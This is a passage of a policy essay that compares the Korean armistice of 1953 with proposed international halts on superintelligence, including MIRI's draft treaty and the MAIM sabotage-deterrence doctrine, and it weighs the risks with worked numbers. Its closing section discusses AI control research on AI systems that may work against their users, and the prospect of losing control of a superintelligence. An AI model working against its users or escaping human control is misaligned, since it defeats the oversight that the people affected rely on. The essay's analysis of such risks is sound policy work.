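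Elizabeth Salmón, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in North Korea, reported in October 2026 that the number of capital crimes in the country's criminal law had risen from 8 to 16. She also raised the deaths of North Korean soldiers sent to fight for Russia against Ukraine. Over 2,000 of about 14,000 have reportedly been killed, according to VOA's *UN special rapporteur warns North Korea’s human rights situation has worsened*. That toll is more than twice the clash deaths counted above.

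It is hardest to judge how much of this the halt caused. Kim Il Sung's state was almost five years old when the fighting stopped, and its methods did not come from the armistice. The famine followed from decisions in Pyongyang and the loss of Soviet trade. But the halt left that state in place, and the standoff gives its leaders a reason to keep a huge army and to treat South Korean films as a weapon.

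China also has an unfinished civil war, with Taiwan, and still opened its economy after 1978, which suggests that the halt did not force North Korea's leaders to keep their country closed. But the division it preserved made opening up more dangerous for them, because the North faces a richer state with twice its population, whereas China is far larger than Taiwan. If northerners could travel and trade freely, they might want to join the South, as East Germans chose to join West Germany in 1990.

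### What else could have happened in 1953

Another year of war on the same front would almost certainly have been worse, since it would probably have ended near the same place with many more dead. The prisoners would have gained if more fighting had won them better terms, but the armistice already protected them from a forced return.

The effects of a wider war are harder to judge. In May 1953 the American Joint Chiefs recommended that, if the talks failed, the United States should attack China from the air and sea, launch a ground offensive to push the front north, and use atomic weapons. This might have unified Korea under Rhee, but it might also have brought in the Soviet Union, China's ally, which had atomic weapons of its own.

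Someone who gives great weight to life in the North since 1953 could still think a wider war would have been worth the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would have killed one million more people, who each lost 40 years of life, and had an even chance of unifying Korea. Suppose also that unification would have added an average of five years to the lives of the 40 million or so people who have lived in the North since. The expected gain would be 100 million years of life, against 40 million lost, so the war would look justified by a margin of 60 million years.

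A general war with the Soviet Union that killed 50 million people would have taken two billion years of life. A 3 per cent chance of such a war would have cancelled the whole advantage, and nobody in 1953 could have been confident that the risk was lower.

The calculation also relies on hindsight about the South. In 1953 it was a poor dictatorship whose police and soldiers had killed tens of thousands of suspected leftists in the summer of 1950. A unified Korea under Rhee would not have been like today's South Korea, at least for a long time, and the northerners who had fought him would have had good reason to fear him.

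Negotiated unification would have been the best outcome if anyone could have achieved it. In July 1953 the US National Security Council adopted the aim of a unified, neutral Korea, offering to give up American bases and a security pact in return. But it wanted the southern state to survive almost unchanged, so the communist side would have had to give up the North Korean government, which it had just fought for three years to save. Austria got such a deal in 1955, when the occupying powers left and it became neutral, but it had a single government that all four powers recognised and had not just fought a civil war.

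Vietnam shows what could happen when rivals promised to unify without trusting each other. At Geneva in July 1954, a month after the Korean talks failed there, the parties agreed to hold elections across Vietnam in 1956. The elections never took place, and the war that followed killed well over a million people before the North won in 1975. Korea's armistice at least set no date for one government to give way.

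The halt was a good result compared with what the leaders of 1953 could probably have achieved otherwise. That supports the decision to stop the war, but not everything the governments did or failed to do afterwards.

### What South Koreans want now

South Koreans are increasingly willing to live with two Koreas. The table shows three surveys, reported in The Korea Times' *Less than half of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026), The Korea Times' *Less than 40 % of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026) and The Asia Business Daily's *Six Out of Ten South Koreans Recognize North Korea as a State*.

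| Survey | Dates | Adults asked | Unification is necessary | On living apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unification Ministry | 2–8 December 2025 | 1,005 | – | About 70% back a "peaceful two-state relationship oriented toward unification" |
| Korea Institute for National Unification | 2–24 April 2026 | 1,003 | 48.2% | 66.9% say unification is not needed if the Koreas can coexist peacefully |
| Seoul National University | 1–26 July 2026 | 1,200 | 39% | 31.5%, a record, prefer the present division |

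Much of the gap between 48.2 and 39 per cent probably comes from the answers people could choose from. Almost everyone took a side in the institute's 2025 survey, where 49 per cent called unification necessary and 51 per cent unnecessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *More Than Half of South Koreans Say "Unification Is Not Necessary"* (2025). In the university's survey, 32.2 per cent said it was unnecessary and nearly 29 per cent chose neither. Among those who took a side, about 55 per cent thought it necessary. In a July 2026 poll by the president's advisory council on unification, 64.1 per cent thought it necessary, according to Seoul Shinmun's *이재명 정부 대북정책 긍정 평가 49.2%…통일 필요성은 64.1%* (2026).

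Trends within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. In the university's survey, the share calling unification unnecessary has more than doubled from 15.1 per cent in 2007. Only about a quarter of people in their twenties now call it necessary. The institute finds that the preference for coexistence has risen for years, regardless of who governed in Seoul or how the two Koreas were getting on, according to Segye Ilbo's *'통일 필요' 응답 2년연속 절반 미달…'北에 무관심' 최고치* (2026).

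This does not mean South Koreans are content with the armistice, because the institute asked about coexistence without war, which the armistice does not guarantee. In the university's survey, 78.3 per cent thought dialogue and compromise with the northern government impossible, and 61.1 per cent wanted South Korea to have its own nuclear weapons. Pollsters cannot survey the 26 million people in the North, who have suffered most under the armistice.

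### Negative and positive peace

In the 1960s the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, one of the founders of peace research, distinguished between negative peace, the absence of fighting, and positive peace, which also requires removing the causes of violence. Korea has had a fairly good negative peace since 1953, with interruptions, but very little positive peace. The original dispute remains, the two states still have no agreed border at sea, and the North has built a nuclear arsenal.

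In "Violence, Peace, and Peace Research" (1969), Galtung argued that a society does violence to people when it keeps them from living as long or as well as they could, even if nobody attacks them. He called this structural violence. By that definition, the ten-year gap in life expectancy is a form of violence, and a treaty that ended the war without changing life in the North would still not bring positive peace.

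The economist Kenneth Boulding objected in "Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung" (1977) that this stretches the word too far, because poverty and war have different causes and need different remedies. His objection has some force in Korea. The measures that kept the armies apart did nothing about hunger in the North, and feeding people there would not have settled who should govern Korea. But treating poverty and war as separate problems can make it easy to leave the camps and the hunger out of an account of Korean peace.

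People who accept the same facts can therefore still disagree about whether the halt succeeded. Someone who compares it with the war of 1953, and cares most about avoiding another, will call it a success, while someone who compares the North with the South will point to the 26 million people still living under the North's government. They may also disagree about whether a government may risk its own people's lives to free others, which is a moral question that casualty figures can't settle.

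The same disagreement affects diplomacy. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch called for any talks with the North to cover rights and security together, according to The Korea Times' *HRW urges UN to address N. Korean human rights situation* (2026). Salmón also wants accountability, but she stressed in May 2025 that "human rights cannot thrive without peace", as Global Issues' *‘Silence is complicity,’ warns activist who fled DPR Korea* (2025) reported.

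The North's behaviour after the 2014 inquiry supports both of them. It rejected the report but at first held family reunions and invited the UN's human rights chief to visit, which suggests criticism had some effect. In December 2014 the Security Council put human rights in the North on its agenda, and the North reversed several of these steps. At the summits of 2018 and 2019 the leaders discussed separated families but, according to the UN human rights office, no other human rights issue.

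## Whether a monitored standoff would be acceptable for AI risk

An AI halt would at best bring what Galtung called negative peace. Writers on AI usually use the Cold War nuclear rivalry as their comparison, as in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which describes a "tense but stable standoff". Nobody appears to have published a comparison between an AI halt and the Korean armistice, so no specialist in either field has had a chance to correct the one made here.

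Two published proposals on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, come closest to a halt of the Korean kind. In one, governments agree to stop development and inspect each other. In the other, each government threatens to wreck any rival project that goes too far.

### A halt by agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, believes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from its technical governance team drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China to put off building one, possibly for decades. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent,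 and that no government tolerates such odds in the nuclear industry.

The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Training sets the internal numbers that determine what the system does, and the computation is measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic on a chip. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to hand over the code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

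To enforce this, each government would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register it. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

The draft also restricts research. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount, so a limit on computation alone would soon have little effect. The restrictions would cover work on making training much cheaper, making general-purpose models much more capable, improving AI chips, and spreading training over many small sites. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus.

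They admit that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, cost the industry money and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the race is worse even on that last point, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have unrivaled power. They also concede that no government is yet willing to sign.

### A halt by threat

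Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed the other kind of halt in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build AI that could dominate it, first by hacking and eventually perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

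Their proposals would make this threat more orderly. Governments would discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, agree on a series of steps from mild to severe, refrain from fortifying their data centres, and let rivals verify what they were doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by presenting MAIM as a way to get through "some years" until states can build something easier to verify.

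The simplest form of MAIM does not need a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default that governments could drift into. This resembles Korea after 1958, when the two sides had stopped limiting weapons and relied on the expected losses from a war to deter each other. MIRI's draft is closer to the armistice the generals signed in 1953.

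### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the two governments published. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

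That month the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a meeting in the United States that the two countries expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* summarises him as also wanting cooperation alongside competition.

Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a declaration that Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes as symbolic. Trump said that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good. Bessent later told CNBC that the two had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has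 also declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI.

The incident channel is progress, since a hotline was on MIRI's list of steps that governments could take at once. But it is like having the telephone at Panmunjom without a demarcation line, because it may help with an accident and doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

### Where the line would be

In 1953 each army stopped roughly where it stood, so neither had to give up much ground. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations for training a model is well below what AI developers already use. By August 2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation because inspectors can measure it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error, because nobody can reliably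 predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so nobody knows how much computation is dangerous.

The band between 10^22 and 10^24 works somewhat like the DMZ. Little is allowed there without permission, so an unapproved run stands out before it reaches the dangerous range.

A numerical threshold is also more precise than a pencil line, but the capability it allows would change over time. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling to a third each year, then after a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would produce what a run of 10^24 produces today. If the research ban slowed progress so that training became only 1.2 times as efficient each year, the same change would take about 25 years. The threshold therefore depends on the research ban, and nobody has settled what the ban would cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier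 AI Research* (2026), a later MIRI paper on checking such a ban, does not specify where its boundary should lie. Scher and colleagues would restrict methods that "significantly" increase a model's general abilities. Lawyers could argue over that word for as long as officers argued over the armistice's phrase for permitted weapons, "of the same effectiveness and the same type".

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a different line for MAIM. They would have governments threaten sabotage above all against fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line is too close to the danger and too unclear. AI systems take over research gradually, so a rival might never see a single step that justified an attack. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.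 Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Korea is a less reassuring example, because the North invaded in 1950 while American intentions were unclear.

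### Who would inspect

Korea's neutral inspectors could report little unless both camps agreed. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would instead work inside each other's data centres, and either side could refuse a training run. The coalition's technical staff would pass everything they learned to both governments, so neither would need the other's agreement to get the findings. Both governments would also keep using their own spies and satellites.

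The register of chips would also provide what the inspectors at Uiju lacked, a list of what each side already had.

But the draft repeats the armistice's worst procedural fault. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China and asked for a challenge inspection, the council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could veto the inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. That rule would be better here too, although no member asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A veto would at least look suspicious, as North Korea's refusal to show a flight log did, and the United States could still act on its own intelligence.

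The methods for checking compliance are immature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that no single method would be enough but several together might be, and that work on them must start early because some of it cannot be hurried. Inspectors cannot remotely confirm what today's chips are computing, so they would have to be in the building or the chips would have to stay off. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for a dedicated verification project in an American national laboratory, because rivals will find it hard to sustain an agreement they cannot check.

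Inspectors could also detect the training of a new model more easily than forbidden research by an existing one. Scher and colleagues did not consider this a serious gap, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a good deal since then, so anyone who revived the draft would first have to re-examine that assumption.

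### What would deter a breach

MIRI's draft would let members hack the systems, seize the chips or bomb the data centres of a government or company that kept working towards superintelligence after sanctions and other pressure. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but countries outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise.

Critics of MAIM doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. MIRI argues in its essay that developers could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja also quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

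Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader values superintelligence at 100, a wrecked project at −10 and a voluntary stop at 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, going ahead is worth 100(1 − s) − 10s, which stays above zero until s passes about 91 per cent. If the rival also threatened other punishment, so that failure was worth −100, sabotage would only need to succeed more than half the time to deter the leader. This supports MIRI's worry that a threat to wreck projects would grow into a threat of wider war.

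Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone what it intended. They also doubt that any government would keep racing if it expected such a response.

The North Korean raids of 1966 to 1969 suggest that the threat of war would not deter small breaches, because war is too large a response to them. A government would find it hard to justify bombing a data centre just because the models there had become slightly better at research.

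In Korea, too, the threat was mainly to respond to an attack. Under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival finishes its AI project, based on its own estimate of how close the rival is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing such threats have sometimes launched preventive wars. Quiet sabotage may also become harder as security improves. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

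### Who would restrain allies and firms

Syngman Rhee nearly wrecked the armistice from inside the southern alliance. In an AI halt, the parties most likely to play his role are companies and smaller states. Washington had leverage over Rhee because his army could not fight for long without American ammunition. AI developers are similarly dependent on advanced chips, which they need to train large models. The supply of those chips depends on a few companies, the most important being TSMC in Taiwan.

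Taiwan could not easily sign an agreement alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could instead declare itself bound, as it has with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A similar arrangement worked in Korea, where the armistice covered Rhee's army without his signature.

Washington also had to offer Rhee inducements to get his consent. The draft offers reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and provides for sanctions if they refuse. At home, governments could compensate the owners of chips, and could pay researchers to do other work, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

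Governments might not want to restrain their own companies. MIRI's essay suggests that a government may let its companies race because it fears losing the lead if it interferes. Trump has taken a similar position in public.

The halt would also need far more participants than the armistice. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. But each added country is another that could break out. If ten states each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of breaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 5 per cent.

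### What would happen after a suspected breach

Under the draft, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can ask for more documents or approve an inspection, and the accused must then open the site within 24 hours. The Korean MAC had no such deadlines. But a council with two members would deadlock as the MAC did, and the accuser would then have to decide alone whether to attack.

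A state that acted on every alarm would often be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has a secret project in 2 per cent of years, and that spies notice 80 per cent of real projects but wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. If inspectors then recognised 90 per cent of real projects and wrongly accused 5 per cent of innocent sites, a positive finding would raise the chance of a real breach to about 75 per cent. The strongest argument for inspections under either proposal is that they would prevent many attacks on innocent sites.

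The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could help in the first hours, but Korea's telephone lines tended to go dead when relations were at their worst. A government hiding a project would also have no reason to answer honestly.

### More like the arms limits than the line

An AI halt restricts what each side may have, so it resembles the armistice's limit on weapons more than its demarcation line. The line still stands, but the weapons limit collapsed a year after inspections broke down.

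Breaches would be hard to see. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but a hundred such groups, or 1,600 chips, would need about a week. The chips would cost around 50 million dollars at 2025 prices, which is little for a state. They would draw just over a megawatt, so they would fit in an ordinary building and be much easier to hide than an invasion. One run of this size would probably not be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, but the hidden site would become more useful every year as algorithms improved.

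The temptation to break the limit would also grow, as it did in Korea. AI companies under a halt would know that a larger system was possible, own many of the chips needed to build it, and perhaps learn of more efficient methods that researchers had stumbled on. Scher and colleagues fear sudden advances most, because these would come without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

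The worst difference is that a single breach of an AI halt might be irreversible. An army can undo a crossing of the Korean line by pushing the soldiers back, and sabotage is supposed to do the same to a forbidden AI project. But a trained model is a file that its owners can copy to another site, so an attack that comes a week late may achieve nothing. The armistice has survived hundreds of thousands of alleged violations, whereas MIRI's draft assumes that an AI halt could not survive a single successful one, because one superintelligence, built anywhere, might be impossible to undo.

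### Why it might hold anyway

Advanced chips pass through far fewer hands than weapons did in 1953. A few companies that depend on one another's specialised equipment make most of them, so inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory. Large data centres also use so much power and give off so much heat that their owners could not easily put them underground. But governments would have to trace, one by one, the chips that companies have already sold.

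There are also few people who can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. According to the draft's commentary, a handful of researchers with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI might still escape notice.

The best reason to hope that a halt would hold is that a superintelligence might threaten its own builders. A jet smuggled into Korea endangered only the enemy, so each army gained by cheating. If a government believed that building a superintelligence would kill its own people too, it would gain nothing by doing so in secret, and the halt would be more stable than the armistice's limit on weapons was.

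The halt then depends on whether leaders believe in the danger, and go on believing in it. MIRI's preamble would have signatories declare their alarm that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. The commanders in 1953 avoided any such declaration. Governments that disagree about the danger could more easily sign an AI halt without the preamble, but they would then have less reason to keep to the halt. Trump recently called AI "almost completely good". A government that came to trust its own engineers to control a superintelligence would again have something to gain by cheating.

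### A halt as bought time

Scher and colleagues want the halt to be temporary. They leave the exact conditions for ending it open, but the possibilities they list include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring.

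The Geneva conference of 1954, which ended without a Korean peace settlement, shows what can happen when negotiators put off deciding how a halt will end. The draft AI agreement calls for a review conference every three years, but only its council could amend it, by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt going indefinitely. Ending the halt also poses a commitment problem, since each would fear that the other would race ahead once the limits were gone. Unlike the armistice, the draft lets a country withdraw with a year's notice, but only after it has given up its large clusters of AI chips.

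Whether a halt is worth having depends on how likely it is to last until researchers have solved the problem. Suppose racing now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the figure MIRI uses in its argument. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the risk falls to 1 per cent if the halt lasts long enough and rises to 15 per cent if it collapses early, because governments would then race more hastily and with less trust. If S is the chance that the halt lasts, the total risk in per cent is 15 − 14S.

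| Annual chance that the halt collapses | Solution after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

With these numbers, the halt reduces the danger if it has more than a 36 per cent chance of lasting until the solution arrives. If the yearly risk of collapse were 0.5 to 2 per cent, the range suggested earlier for Korea, a 20-year halt would meet that condition. A 50-year halt would too, though only just at 2 per cent.

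A new halt would probably do worse than an old one. At the rates in Fortna's data on ceasefires, including the high rate in the first year, about 57 per cent of new halts would last 20 years, which gives a total risk of about 7 per cent. That is a modest improvement on 10 per cent, and it holds only if halts on AI are no more fragile than halts in war. The reasons given above suggest that they are more fragile. The same calculation supports MAIM only as a short-term measure. Even with a 5 per cent annual risk of collapse, it would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years.

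### A standing halt

Some people might be content with a permanent halt. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an American Democrat, wrote in November 2026 that Congress should ban artificial superintelligence. Her statement included no condition for lifting the ban. The case for a permanent halt is that people could keep the AI they already have, which does not wear out as the weapons of 1953 did. South Korea became rich under an armistice that was meant to be temporary. And if nobody ever learns how to control a superintelligence, only a permanent halt would be safe.

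The numbers are much less favourable on this position, because no solution ever arrives to end the risk, and any constant annual chance of collapse makes collapse nearly certain over a long enough time. With a 1 per cent annual chance of collapse and a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe afterwards, the risk over a century is about 9.5 per cent, almost the same as racing now. To bring it down to about 1.4 per cent, the annual chance of collapse would have to be 0.1 per cent, and 73 years of Korean peace is far too short a record to establish a rate that low.

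The delay still has value. A halt with a 1 per cent annual risk of collapse would last a hundred years on average, and the people who lived during it would not consider it a failure. Korea's armistice has already benefited two generations in this way. But a standing halt on AI would be acceptable only to someone who valued the delay for itself or expected the risk of collapse to fall steeply over time.

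### Too costly, or too fragile

Some people oppose a halt because of the good that better AI might have done in the meantime. In the earlier example, a 20-year halt with a 2 per cent annual risk of collapse cut the danger from 10 to 5.7 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, that would save an expected 350 million lives or so. The halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if better AI would have prevented more than 17 million deaths in each of those 20 years, which is over a quarter of all deaths in the world.

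For someone who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller, the same calculation gives 3.5 million lives, or about 174,000 a year, and better medicine alone might save that many. The disagreement over whether a halt would give up too much is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence is. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and benefits other than longer life, which would weaken it. A halt would also harm some people more than others, as the armistice did in Korea, where the North's people suffered most. A patient who needed a drug that AI might have found would gain little from a lower risk in the next decade.

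Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still oppose a halt because it is too fragile. If a collapse would leave the world worse off than an early race, governments should not start a halt that is likely to fail. In the example above, a 20-year halt breaks even at an annual collapse risk of about 5 per cent, which ten states would reach if each had a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking the halt in a given year. If a failed halt did no extra harm, so that the risk after a collapse was the same 10 per cent as before, even an unreliable halt would be worth trying. That extra harm is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on whether governments would come out of a failed halt with better safety research and working inspections, or with hidden data centres and resentment of each other.

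### People and AI systems

A "monitored standoff" could also be one between people and AI systems they watch but do not trust. Scher and colleagues mention a research programme called AI control, which tries to get useful work from systems that may be working against their users. Like the arrangements at Panmunjom, it relies on limited access, constant observation and rules that assume bad faith. But each Korean army could hurt the other badly, and neither could quickly become a thousand times stronger. AI systems also haven't signed any agreement, and nobody can yet tell reliably what such a system would count as a loss, so there is little basis for deterring them. In an essay of 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Monitoring may be a reasonable way to use systems that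 are weaker than their watchers or about as capable, but governments would then need to agree on a halt to keep them that way.
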